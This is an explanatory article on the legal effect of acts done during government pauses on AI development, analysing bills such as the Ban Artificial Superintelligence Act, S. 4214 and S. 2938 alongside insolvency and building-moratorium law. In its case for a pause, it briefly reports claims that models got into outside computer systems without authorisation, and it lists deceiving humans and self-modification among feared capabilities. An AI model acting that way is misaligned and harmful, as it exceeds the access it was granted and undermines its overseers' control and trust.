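# Government pauses on AI development: the legal effect of acts done while a pause is in force

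## What a government pause is and what the law can do to an act done during it

A government pause on AI development is a temporary legal ban on specified AI work, which a legislature imposes by statute or a government department by order. It is one kind of moratorium. FindLaw's *Moratorium*, an entry from *Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law*, gives that word three senses: an authorised delay in meeting an obligation such as a debt, a waiting period set by an authority, and a suspension of activity. Governments have declared moratoriums on mortgage repayments, evictions and building. People still signed leases, poured foundations and filed lawsuits while these were in force, and judges then had to decide what legal effect those acts had.

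A pause on AI would raise the same problem. Suppose a company trains a model during a pause and sells access to it. A fine or a prison sentence would punish the company and its managers, but it would not settle whether the customer has to pay, whether the company may keep the model, or what happens to other people's claims and contracts in the meantime. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress that contains a pause, has not become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Courts have therefore had no breach of it to rule on, and any answer for AI rests on analogy with older fields such as insolvency, merger control and financial regulation.

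### How a pause differs from a ban, a licence and a company's own delay

A permanent ban and a pause can forbid the same act, but people expect a pause to end. The parties to a contract for banned work can wind it up because it has no future. If the work is only paused, each party has to decide whether to wait, and a court may later have to decide how waiting affected their rights. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a bill that would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

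An approval requirement of this sort is a licensing duty. Nobody may do the act without permission, but an official can give permission at any time to an applicant who meets the conditions. During a pause, nobody can apply for permission unless the statute provides for exemptions. A standstill, such as the one companies face when planning large mergers, is a duty not to carry out a planned act until an authority has decided on it.

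In practice, a licensing order can stop an activity as thoroughly as a pause. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a private letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the letter required the company to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. NDTV Profit reports in *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) that officials first let a select group of US companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and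 that access began to return the next day. For nearly three weeks, most customers were in the same position as they would have been under a pause. Legally, though, the order was a permission requirement, so Anthropic had to satisfy the department rather than wait for a set date, and officials could admit some users before others.

A pause that a company imposes on itself does not legally bind anyone. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He will extend the delay if safety progress does not satisfy him by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He was equally free to shorten it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, also objects that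 nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the real one. The post does identify one legal constraint, which is that Anthropic disclosed a delay to pretraining in the filing for its share offering, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But that liability would arise under securities law, and secretly starting training early would not have weakened Anthropic's contracts with customers. In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained about earlier voluntary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

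Amodei opposes pausing AI development, but he wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait. Diario TI describes the proposal in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A statutory waiting period is a moratorium in the dictionary's second sense, and courts would face much the same problems if a developer violated the waiting period as they would if it violated a pause.

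### What can happen to the forbidden act

The response that affects the act least is to punish the person and leave the act's legal effect unchanged. A taxi driver who breaks the speed limit on the way to the station may have to pay a fine, but the passenger still owes the fare. Legislatures can also add punishment to any of the other consequences, and often do.

An agreement is unenforceable when it exists but a party cannot get a court to compel performance. Unlicensed lending is a common example. Under section 26 of the United Kingdom's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, an agreement that a person makes while carrying on a regulated activity without the necessary authorisation is "unenforceable against the other party", so an unauthorised lender cannot use the courts to collect. Section 26(2) entitles the borrower to recover money already paid, with compensation for any loss from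 having parted with it. The bar applies only to the lender, so the loss falls on the firm that committed the breach. *Money Lending Business*, by the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes a judge's summary of *Helden v Strathmore* (2010), in which the High Court found that a lender had broken the authorisation rule and that its loans were unenforceable.

A voidable act has full effect until a court or authority sets it aside. If a seller lies about a used car's mileage, the buyer still becomes the owner and owes the price. The sale stands unless the buyer chooses to have it undone, if necessary in court.

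A void act has no legal effect from the start, whether or not anyone objects. When a man who already has a wife goes through a wedding ceremony with another woman, English law recognises no second marriage, even if the couple live together contentedly for thirty years and nobody ever complains. (Lawyers dispute how sharp the line between void and voidable acts is when the government is the one acting.)

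Under conditional validity, an act's legal effect depends on a later official decision. In England, when a family agrees to settle an injured child's damages claim, the settlement is not valid until a judge approves it, and either side can withdraw before then.

A single agreement can move from one of these categories to another. The law firm Birkett Long describes a bank that had made more than 1,400 loans to buyers of timeshare property, with about £47 million payable, before it emerged that the broker was not authorised to do the work. The bank faced losing the loans and claims for repayment. It said that it had not broken the rule on purpose, and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, ordered retrospective validation, which makes such agreements enforceable. Even so, the firm's headline was that the loans "may be unenforceable". A power to approve agreements afterwards can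 protect an honest party from a harsh rule, but both sides may spend a long time not knowing whether their agreement is enforceable.

### Legal acts and physical acts

Unenforceability, voidability, voidness and conditional validity all apply to legal acts. A contract, a share transfer or a court filing changes people's rights because a rule of law gives it that power. A legislature can withhold that power, and a court can then treat the contract or transfer as if it had never been made, so that no debt arose and no shares changed hands.

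The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished nullity from punishment in *The Concept of Law* (1961), disagreeing with earlier theorists who had described nullity as a kind of sanction. A rule that a will needs two witnesses tells people how to make a will, and there would be no rule left if wills without witnesses were equally valid. By contrast, the criminal prohibition on theft would still make sense as a standard of conduct without a penalty.

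A training run, the computation that produces a model, does not depend on legal recognition. Chips do arithmetic and produce a file of numbers, the weights, which make up the model. If a statute declared the run void, the weights would still exist. The state can punish the people responsible. It can seize the weights or order their deletion, but this works only if officials find every copy. It can also try to reverse the run's effects, for instance by taking the profits or banning use of the model. Sanders and Casar's summary includes a physical remedy, giving the new regulator the task of supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence".

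A bigamous wedding shows the same split. A judge can hold that there was never a marriage, but the guests still ate the dinner and the caterer is still owed payment.

Much of what AI companies do has both a legal and a physical side. According to The Standard, the House version of the bill would stop developers from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems during the pause, and from deploying unreleased ones. Training, modification and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose) are physical acts. Deployment usually combines a physical act, running the model on servers, with a legal one, granting a licence that gives the customer a right to use the model and the developer a right to payment. If a clause made every act in breach void, it would cancel the licence but leave the servers running. If it only imposed a fine, the developer could still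 collect the licence fee and treat the fine as a cost of doing business. A drafter therefore has to set a consequence for each part of the forbidden activity.

Even when a legal act is void, its nullity does not reverse what the parties have already done under it. If a licence turns out to be void after the customer has paid and downloaded the weights, the developer still has the money and the customer still has the copy. A court has to order repayment and deletion separately.

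Physical acts also differ in how long the state has to intervene. The Commerce Department could halt access to Fable 5 because access is ongoing. Anthropic had finished training the model by June 2026, so an order issued then could not have prevented the training.

### The worth of an act, the rights that wait and the rights that return

Justia's dictionary entry for *moratorium* gives the example of a government suspending mortgage repayments during a financial crisis. Suppose a lender ignores the moratorium and sells a borrower's house. Whether the buyer gets good title depends on the legal effect of a sale made in breach.

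Other borrowers have lenders who obey the pause. Those lenders' right to the monthly instalment is suspended, which means that it still exists but they cannot enforce it for the time being. These borrowers need to know whether interest builds up meanwhile and whether the lender's deadline for suing keeps running. A ruling that the sale of the first house was void does not settle either question.

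When the moratorium ends, someone has to decide whether a borrower who has missed six instalments owes all six the next morning or can pay them at the end of the loan. This is a question of revival, the return to force of a suspended claim, right or law. The answer to one question about a moratorium doesn't determine the answers to the others. A legislature could treat forbidden sales as void and make the missed instalments payable at once, or let the sales stand and spread the instalments over years.

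The word "moratorium" can mean a delay of obligations, which mainly suspends rights, or a halt to activity, which mainly forbids acts. A single pause law can do both.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a pause law takes effect on 1 March 2027 and lasts 180 days. It ends on 28 August if the count leaves out the first day, as rules for legal deadlines commonly do. By 1 March, a developer has completed 60% of a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The House bill would generally begin to apply at 10²⁵ operations. The whole run is twenty times that size, and the unfinished part alone is eight times. The developer rents its computers for $100 million a month. If it must keep paying rent throughout, obeying the pause to the end will cost it nearly $600 million for machines it cannot use for the run.

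The developer stops for 40 days. On 10 April it resumes the run in breach of the law, and it finishes the run on 20 May, having spent $1 billion in all. On 1 June it licenses the model to a customer for $50 million. Another customer has a damages claim against the developer. The pause law stays that claim, so the customer cannot pursue it while the pause lasts. The claim would become time-barred on 1 June, after which it would be too late to sue.

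No legal category can undo the 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations performed between 10 April and 20 May, because they are a physical event. The licence is a legal act, so its status the day after signature depends on the consequence the legislature chose.

| Consequence in the pause law | The $50 million licence on 2 June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Punishment only | It binds both sides. The customer owes the fee, and the developer faces a penalty for the breach. |
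| Unenforceability, on the pattern of section 26 | The developer cannot sue for the fee. If the customer has paid, it can claim the money back. |
| Voidability | It binds both sides unless a court or authority sets it aside. |
| Voidness | It binds neither side, even if both want it to. |
| Conditional validity | Its effect depends on a decision that the authority has yet to make. |

When the prohibition ends on 28 August, the developer may lawfully train again. A licence that was void when the parties signed it would ordinarily stay void, so they would need either a new agreement or a provision in the pause law that revived the old one.

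The customer with the damages claim has broken no rule, and it would face the same problem even if the developer had obeyed the pause throughout. The deadline for its claim falls 92 days into the pause. Unless the law also suspends the time limit, which lawyers call tolling, the claim will expire 88 days before the customer is allowed to pursue it.

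## What current proposals to pause frontier AI say and leave unsaid

Like the invented pause law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a real bill, uses a count of computing operations to decide which models it covers. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It goes further than the other American proposals to stop or slow work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Those proposals would halt data centre construction, require testing before release, or make companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one. Their drafters have given much more thought to what developers may not do than to contracts, claims and deadlines.

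### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent and its pause is not, so a customer who has agreed to buy an AI model can wait for the pause to end but not the ban. Which one applies depends on how superintelligence is defined. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar included any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". They had narrowed this by 23 September. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A model that equals human experts in many fields but surpasses them in few might be permanently banned under the earlier wording but only paused under the later one.

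*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's section-by-section summary sets the threshold for the "advanced" systems covered by the pause at 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many, so the threshold is well below the level of today's leading models.

The bill also has a test based on what a system can do. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. A developer can estimate the number of operations before it starts a run, but it may not discover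 that a model deceives people until it tests the finished product. If the capability is forbidden rather than treated as a warning sign, the developer has already broken the law by then, and a clause voiding every act in breach could invalidate contracts that both sides signed in good faith.

Stan reports that the pause would start at once and could not end until the new regulator, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, was fully staffed. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department as well as approval for each deployment. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development. Companies would therefore not regain their earlier freedom when the pause ended. A developer that had promised to deliver a model "when the pause ends" would still lack permission to deliver it on that day.

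The sponsors' summary sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for people who break the law and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that this penalty means forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and ending its business permanently. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that prison terms could apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside the company, who recklessly violate the law. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. The department could also order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it.

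These penalties would affect customers and lenders differently. A company that loses its authorisation still exists, so it can pay its debts and customers can sue it, whereas dissolution ends the company that owes the money. State law usually softens the effect of dissolution. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a dissolved corporation continues to exist for three years so that it can settle its affairs and defend lawsuits. A customer who had paid in advance could claim in that period, but the government might already have taken the model, the company's most valuable asset.

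Buyers could also be breaking the law. Tom's Guide reports that the ban on superintelligence covers acquiring and distributing it as well as developing it. Someone who knowingly bought a superintelligent system would have a much weaker case for a refund than the innocent borrower whom section 26 protects, since common-law courts are often unwilling to help a party to an illegal contract.

The sponsors' one-page summary contains no rule on the validity of acts that breach the pause, existing contracts, time limits for lawsuits or compensation, though a summary that short is poor evidence of what the bill contains. If Congress passed a pause without such rules, judges would have to infer the consequences from the statute's purpose and the general law of illegal contracts. In the invented example, the developer's managers could be awaiting trial while its lawyers argued, perhaps successfully,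 that the customer still owed $50 million for the licence.

### The Data Center Moratorium Act

In March 2026 Sanders had introduced another bill in the US Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214. It applies to sites that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", and to sites above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling. From the day of enactment, building or upgrading such a site "may not commence or proceed" until Congress has passed laws that require federal approval of AI products, spread the economic gains to workers, and protect consumers and the environment from the effects of data centres. One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium. The word "proceed" means that work on half-finished sites would have to stop.

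The list of required laws would constrain builders more than it would constrain Congress. One Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing a statute, so legislators could end the moratorium with a one-sentence statute without passing any law on the list. A builder who thought Congress had passed every law on the list would still have to wait for the moratorium's express termination.

S. 4214 contains no fine or prison term for someone who builds despite the pause. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. Local authorities issue most building permits in the United States, so the permit condition would mainly affect companies that later needed a federal permit. The federal government could probably ask a court for an injunction, and a company that kept building after the court granted one would risk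 punishment for contempt. People living next to the site would have more difficulty enforcing the pause in court, because the bill has no provision for private lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties can sue to enforce a federal statute only if Congress intended to give them that right.

The bill also has no rule on contracts. Suppose a company has hired a contractor to build a $400 million data centre, and the moratorium begins when the walls are half up. The contractor wants payment for keeping its crew available, the company wants to cancel, and the bank wants to stop lending. All three would have to rely on their contracts and on state law. The bill does not provide for compensation or for suspending deadlines either.

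Suppliers would face a similar problem with exports. The bill requires the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of chips, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres to countries without laws comparable to those the bill lists. This duty would begin on enactment, and the bill makes no exception for orders suppliers have already accepted. Since the United States has not passed those laws itself, few countries, if any, would qualify.

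The moratorium is broad, but it would not have stopped the training run in the invented example. The developer rents computers that are already running, and the bill forbids only building and upgrading. The bill would limit how much computing power companies have in later years but let them keep using what they have now.

### A testing requirement

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced as S. 2938, would leave companies free to train AI systems. It would forbid them to deploy a system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over any materials the department requests, which may include the weights. The bill uses "deploy" to mean giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using the system internally. The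 department would have to report the risks it finds, but it could not block a release because of bad test results.

A violation would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. If the developer in the example released its model on 1 June without joining the programme, the minimum fine would equal the $50 million licence fee after 50 days. This assumes that each day counts as a new violation, which is plausible when a company keeps a model running on its servers for customers. A company that published its weights for anyone to download could argue that it deployed the model only once, on one day.

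The dates in S. 2938 don't fit together. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, but the ban on deployment has no delayed start. Read literally, the ban would stop every release of a covered model until the programme opened, because developers would have nothing to join. Seven years later, the programme would end unless Congress renewed it, but the ban has no expiry date. A judge would probably decide that a duty to take part in a programme applies only while there is one. Still, a company that released a model in the first month would risk penalties of at least $1 million a day if the judge disagreed. The bill doesn't say whether a sale that breaches the ban is valid, and it has no rule on contracts, deadlines or compensation.

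### A waiting period, and the pauses companies choose

Amodei's proposals of 30 November 2026 are principles rather than a bill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls them "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). He wants developers to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, to submit to outside testing, and to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), an authority could stop training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or if its safeguards fell short of the standard for its capabilities. Such an order would resemble a pause for one company. If the company had signed a licence the day before the order,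 the licence would have been lawful when signed, and the dispute would be about whether the company still had to perform it.

Under the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the developer in the example, which finishes its run on 20 May 2027, could not use the model to improve later ones until some date between 19 July and 18 August, or later if the agency extended the wait. It could sell access to customers in the meantime. A breach would happen inside the company, for example if engineers had the new model write code for its successor. Voiding contracts would achieve little, because the company needs no contract to do this. A legislature would have to punish the company or restrict the successor, and officials would need to see enough of the company's internal work to notice the breach.

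Amodei does address one kind of private claim. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies that complied with the new rules would remain liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. A developer that observed the full waiting period and then carelessly caused damage could not use the wait as a defense. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so a developer that completed the federal wait might still have to wait longer under state law.

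Anthropic is trying its own, much shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mynavi News reports that during the wait, the company will still use models it has found safe for internal use in security and safety research. Amodei says delaying the next model's pretraining helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

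The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. But the Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), reports that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. Both reports can be true if the pause came after the release. The pause has no legal definition or published start date, however, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the company has promised to hold back. InfoCom reports that Amodei argues a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

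### European powers and a draft treaty

The European Union can already take a model off the market. Its *AI Act* (2024) presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which brings it under special rules on systemic risk. Under article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under article 101, which has applied since 2 August 2026, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After a recall, national law would decide whether customers could cancel their licences, so the outcome might differ for a French customer and an Irish one with the same licence.

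In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, thinks the bill is unlikely to progress, because bills from individual members very rarely become law.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has published a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill, and track AI chips to check compliance. The halt could last for decades.

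A treaty of this sort creates duties between states. Each state would normally need its own statute to bind companies, and that statute would have to settle what happens to private agreements. If states chose different rules, a developer whose licence was void in the United States might look for a court elsewhere that would enforce it.

### The proposals side by side

In the table, "no rule" means that the full text of the bill contains no such rule. "None reported" means only that the sponsors' summary and press reports do not describe one. "Compensation" means payment for losses that the restriction causes.

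| Proposal | Forbidden act | Trigger | End | Penalty | Validity of acts in breach | Contracts | Deadlines | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the pause) | Training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems; deploying unreleased ones | 10²⁵ operations | Department fully staffed and rules set | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution; forfeiture | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
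| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Use for AI at scale, or size and equipment | New laws, one of which expressly ends the moratorium | No rule, but future permits may depend on compliance | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| S. 2938 | Deploying a model without taking part in testing | More than 10²⁶ operations | Programme ends after 7 years unless renewed; ban has no end date | At least $1 million a day | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
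| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | A large gain in capability | 60 to 90 days, unless extended | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | Supplying a model contrary to a Commission measure | Commission finds a measure necessary | When the measure ends | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | National law | National law | National law | General EU law |
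| Draft treaty | Training above the limit | 10²⁴ operations | No fixed date | National law | National law | National law | National law | National law |

If a pause has no rule on whether a forbidden sale is valid, a judge will decide that after the parties have signed, paid and delivered. Large developers can afford to litigate the question, but a small customer may pay or go without the service because it cannot find out whether the sale is valid.

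### The case for and against a pause

Supporters of a pause argue that developers are losing control of systems they don't understand. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office points to incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside computer systems without authorisation. The office also notes that the major companies have said they would stop if their technology outran their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep their word.

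Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the figure to 85 and repeated that the car has to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI starts improving itself, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous levels. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total. Even the statutory wait that Amodei proposes would add only 12 to 18 months.

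Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams. He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing capability improvements enough for work on risks to keep up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this position depends on the assumption that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, which he says Amodei asserts more than he defends.

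President Donald Trump objects even to measures much milder than a pause, because he sees AI as a race with China that the United States must win. Some people who share Sanders's worries also hesitate. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but he preferred "a more measured approach".

Much of this disagreement is about whether the United States should pause without other countries. Casar said that some opponents, including people in the industry, reject a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. According to the findings in S. 4214, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. The findings also quote Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Sanders and Casar want the government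 to seek international agreements but to start the American pause immediately.

### After the November 2026 elections

None of the three American bills has become law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* lists only one action on that bill, its referral to the Senate commerce committee on 25 March. S. 2938 went to the same committee in 2025. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Actualno. Bills do not carry over from one Congress to the next, so any of the three that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a new number, and they could add rules on contracts and deadlines when they do.

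Casar was still promoting his bill on 30 November, in a reply to Amodei. A Democratic majority would give it a better chance of a hearing, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

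## Defining the forbidden act and treating work already under way

On the day a pause takes effect, developers will have unfinished training runs, models in use by customers and copies of older models in storage. The verb in the prohibition largely determines which of these become unlawful. For example, the data centre moratorium in S. 4214 would let builders finish every site they had already started if it did not include the words "or proceed".

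### What each verb catches

The table applies five verbs to the developer in the invented example, whose run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is 60% complete when the pause begins on 1 March 2027. In the table, the developer also sells access to an older model large enough for the pause to cover. A checkpoint is a copy of the unfinished model, saved during a run so that the developer can restart from there if a chip fails.

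| Nobody may ... | The unfinished run | Stored weights and checkpoints | The older model, already serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| commence a training run | May continue | Lawful | Lawful |
| proceed with a training run | Must stop | Lawful | Lawful |
| train a covered model | Must stop | Lawful | Lawful, but the developer may not train it further |
| possess a covered model | Must stop | Unlawful | Unlawful |
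| deploy a covered model | May continue | Lawful | Open to dispute |

"Deploy" is hard to apply because it can mean releasing a model, which happens on one day, or running it for customers, which goes on for months. The House bill would avoid this problem if, as The Standard reports, it forbids only the deployment of unreleased systems. "Possess" reaches furthest, and could catch a university that downloaded published weights or a cloud company that stores a customer's files without knowing what is in them. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, the government gave owners time to hand them in, but someone who hands in a file of weights may still have another copy.

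A 2026 pause on permits in Texas led to a dispute over whether it also covered processing applications. On 21 September Governor Greg Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, to "halt all permits sought by data centers" during an audit by the electricity grid operator. The letter plainly stopped TCEQ from issuing permits, but National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) found it ambiguous on whether staff could keep processing applications. FracTracker, a watchdog group, later counted 35 steps that TCEQ had taken on data centre projects after the letter. According to Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026), 11 of these steps were approvals of stormwater coverage. In 14 others the agency sped up an application or assigned it to an engineer,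 and it also issued seven certified emissions estimates and three public notices. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them. That reading would allow the engineers' work but not the 11 stormwater approvals.

### Keeping what one already has

A developer that stores weights during a pause could argue that it is not doing anything. The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument about cars in *City of Chicago v. Fulton*. When someone files for bankruptcy, a statutory stay immediately stops creditors from taking various steps to collect old debts. It forbids "any act" to "exercise control over property of the estate", which broadly means the property the debtor owned on filing. Chicago had impounded several people's cars over unpaid fines. The owners filed for bankruptcy and asked for their cars back, and the city refused.

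The owners argued that keeping a car after its owner has demanded it back is an exercise of control over it, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court rules that mere retention of property does not violate 362(a)(3)*. Lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 8–0, holding that merely keeping the cars did not breach this part of the stay. According to the official summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the provision forbids "affirmative acts that would disturb the status quo" as it stood when the debtor filed. A separate section of the bankruptcy statute already orders people to hand over a debtor's property, with exceptions. If the stay also required this, that section would be largely superfluous, and people would have to hand over property that the exceptions let them keep.

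On this reasoning, a developer would not breach a ban on "any act to exercise control over a covered model" by leaving weights and checkpoints where they were on 1 March. Sending a copy to a data centre abroad or loading a checkpoint onto chips to resume training would be an affirmative act that changes the status quo. It is less clear whether the developer could keep serving customers with a model. Running the model is always an act, but serving the same customers in the same way arguably preserves the status quo, whereas selling access in a new country would not.

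*Fulton* interprets one provision of bankruptcy law, so a judge applying a pause law would not have to follow it. The analogy would be strongest if the pause law also had a separate section on surrendering models. Without one, the Court's argument about superfluous words would not apply, and a judge might read "control" more broadly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, noted that the Court had not decided whether other parts of the stay might require a creditor to return property.

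Automation makes the term "affirmative act" harder to apply. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that 419 unexpected faults interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3 model over 54 days, but engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest. A developer could leave such a run going after a pause begins and argue that nobody has done anything since then. A judge would probably answer that the run changes the model every hour, but a drafter can remove the doubt by forbidding anyone to "carry out training or allow it to continue".

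Texas officials relied on a similar distinction. The governor's office said that TCEQ had not taken "any proactive actions" to approve permits, while the agency described the stormwater approvals as "automated authorizations", according to Marfa Public Radio's *TCEQ closes online permitting system* (2026). Builders need stormwater approval to disturb an acre or more of land. The agency eventually shut down its online application system and required physical documents.

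### How building moratoria treat half-finished projects

American courts use the doctrine of vested rights to let some builders finish projects under the old rules after the law changes. In most states, a builder needs a valid permit and must have done substantial work or spent substantial money in good-faith reliance on it.

When the law changes during a project, a builder's right to finish can depend more on the permits it holds than on the money it has spent. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a company was preparing land for housing on the California coast when a new law began to require a special permit for coastal development. The company had permission to subdivide and grade the land and had spent more than $2 million on work such as storm drains and streets, but it did not yet have building permits. The California Supreme Court held that it had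 no vested right to put up the buildings, so it had to apply under the new law. Washington State protects builders much earlier, generally from the day they file a complete application for a building permit.

New York chose a similar point for its data centre moratorium, the first to cover a whole US state, according to CNA's *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July 2026 suspends applications for discretionary state permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. It exempts applications that officials had already found complete. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), approvals that involve no discretion can also continue. The firm suggests that clients consider whether they can redesign a project to fall below 50 megawatts. A threshold for training runs would encourage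 similar redesigns.

The New York order does not mention the renewal of permits that builders already hold, which leaves a gap for projects under construction. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, interpret the omission to mean that renewals are unaffected, but they advise builders to check because the state may interpret the order more broadly. If the order does block renewals, a builder could have the right to finish a project when the moratorium starts but lose it when a permit expires six months later.

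Texas also intervened when projects were close to operating. On 3 August, before the permit pause, Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the grid. ERCOT, the grid operator, then stopped approving the energizing of data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). A company could therefore finish a data centre and install its servers but have no permission to draw power. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres faced possible delays. Projects with their own power plants were unaffected until the September order, which covered their environmental permits.

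Stopping a project at the last step gives the state the most control for the least supervision, because officials only have to withhold a connection. It also wastes the most money, since the owner has already paid for every earlier step. The equivalent for AI is a ban on deployment, which lets a company spend $1 billion on a model before finding out whether it can sell the model.

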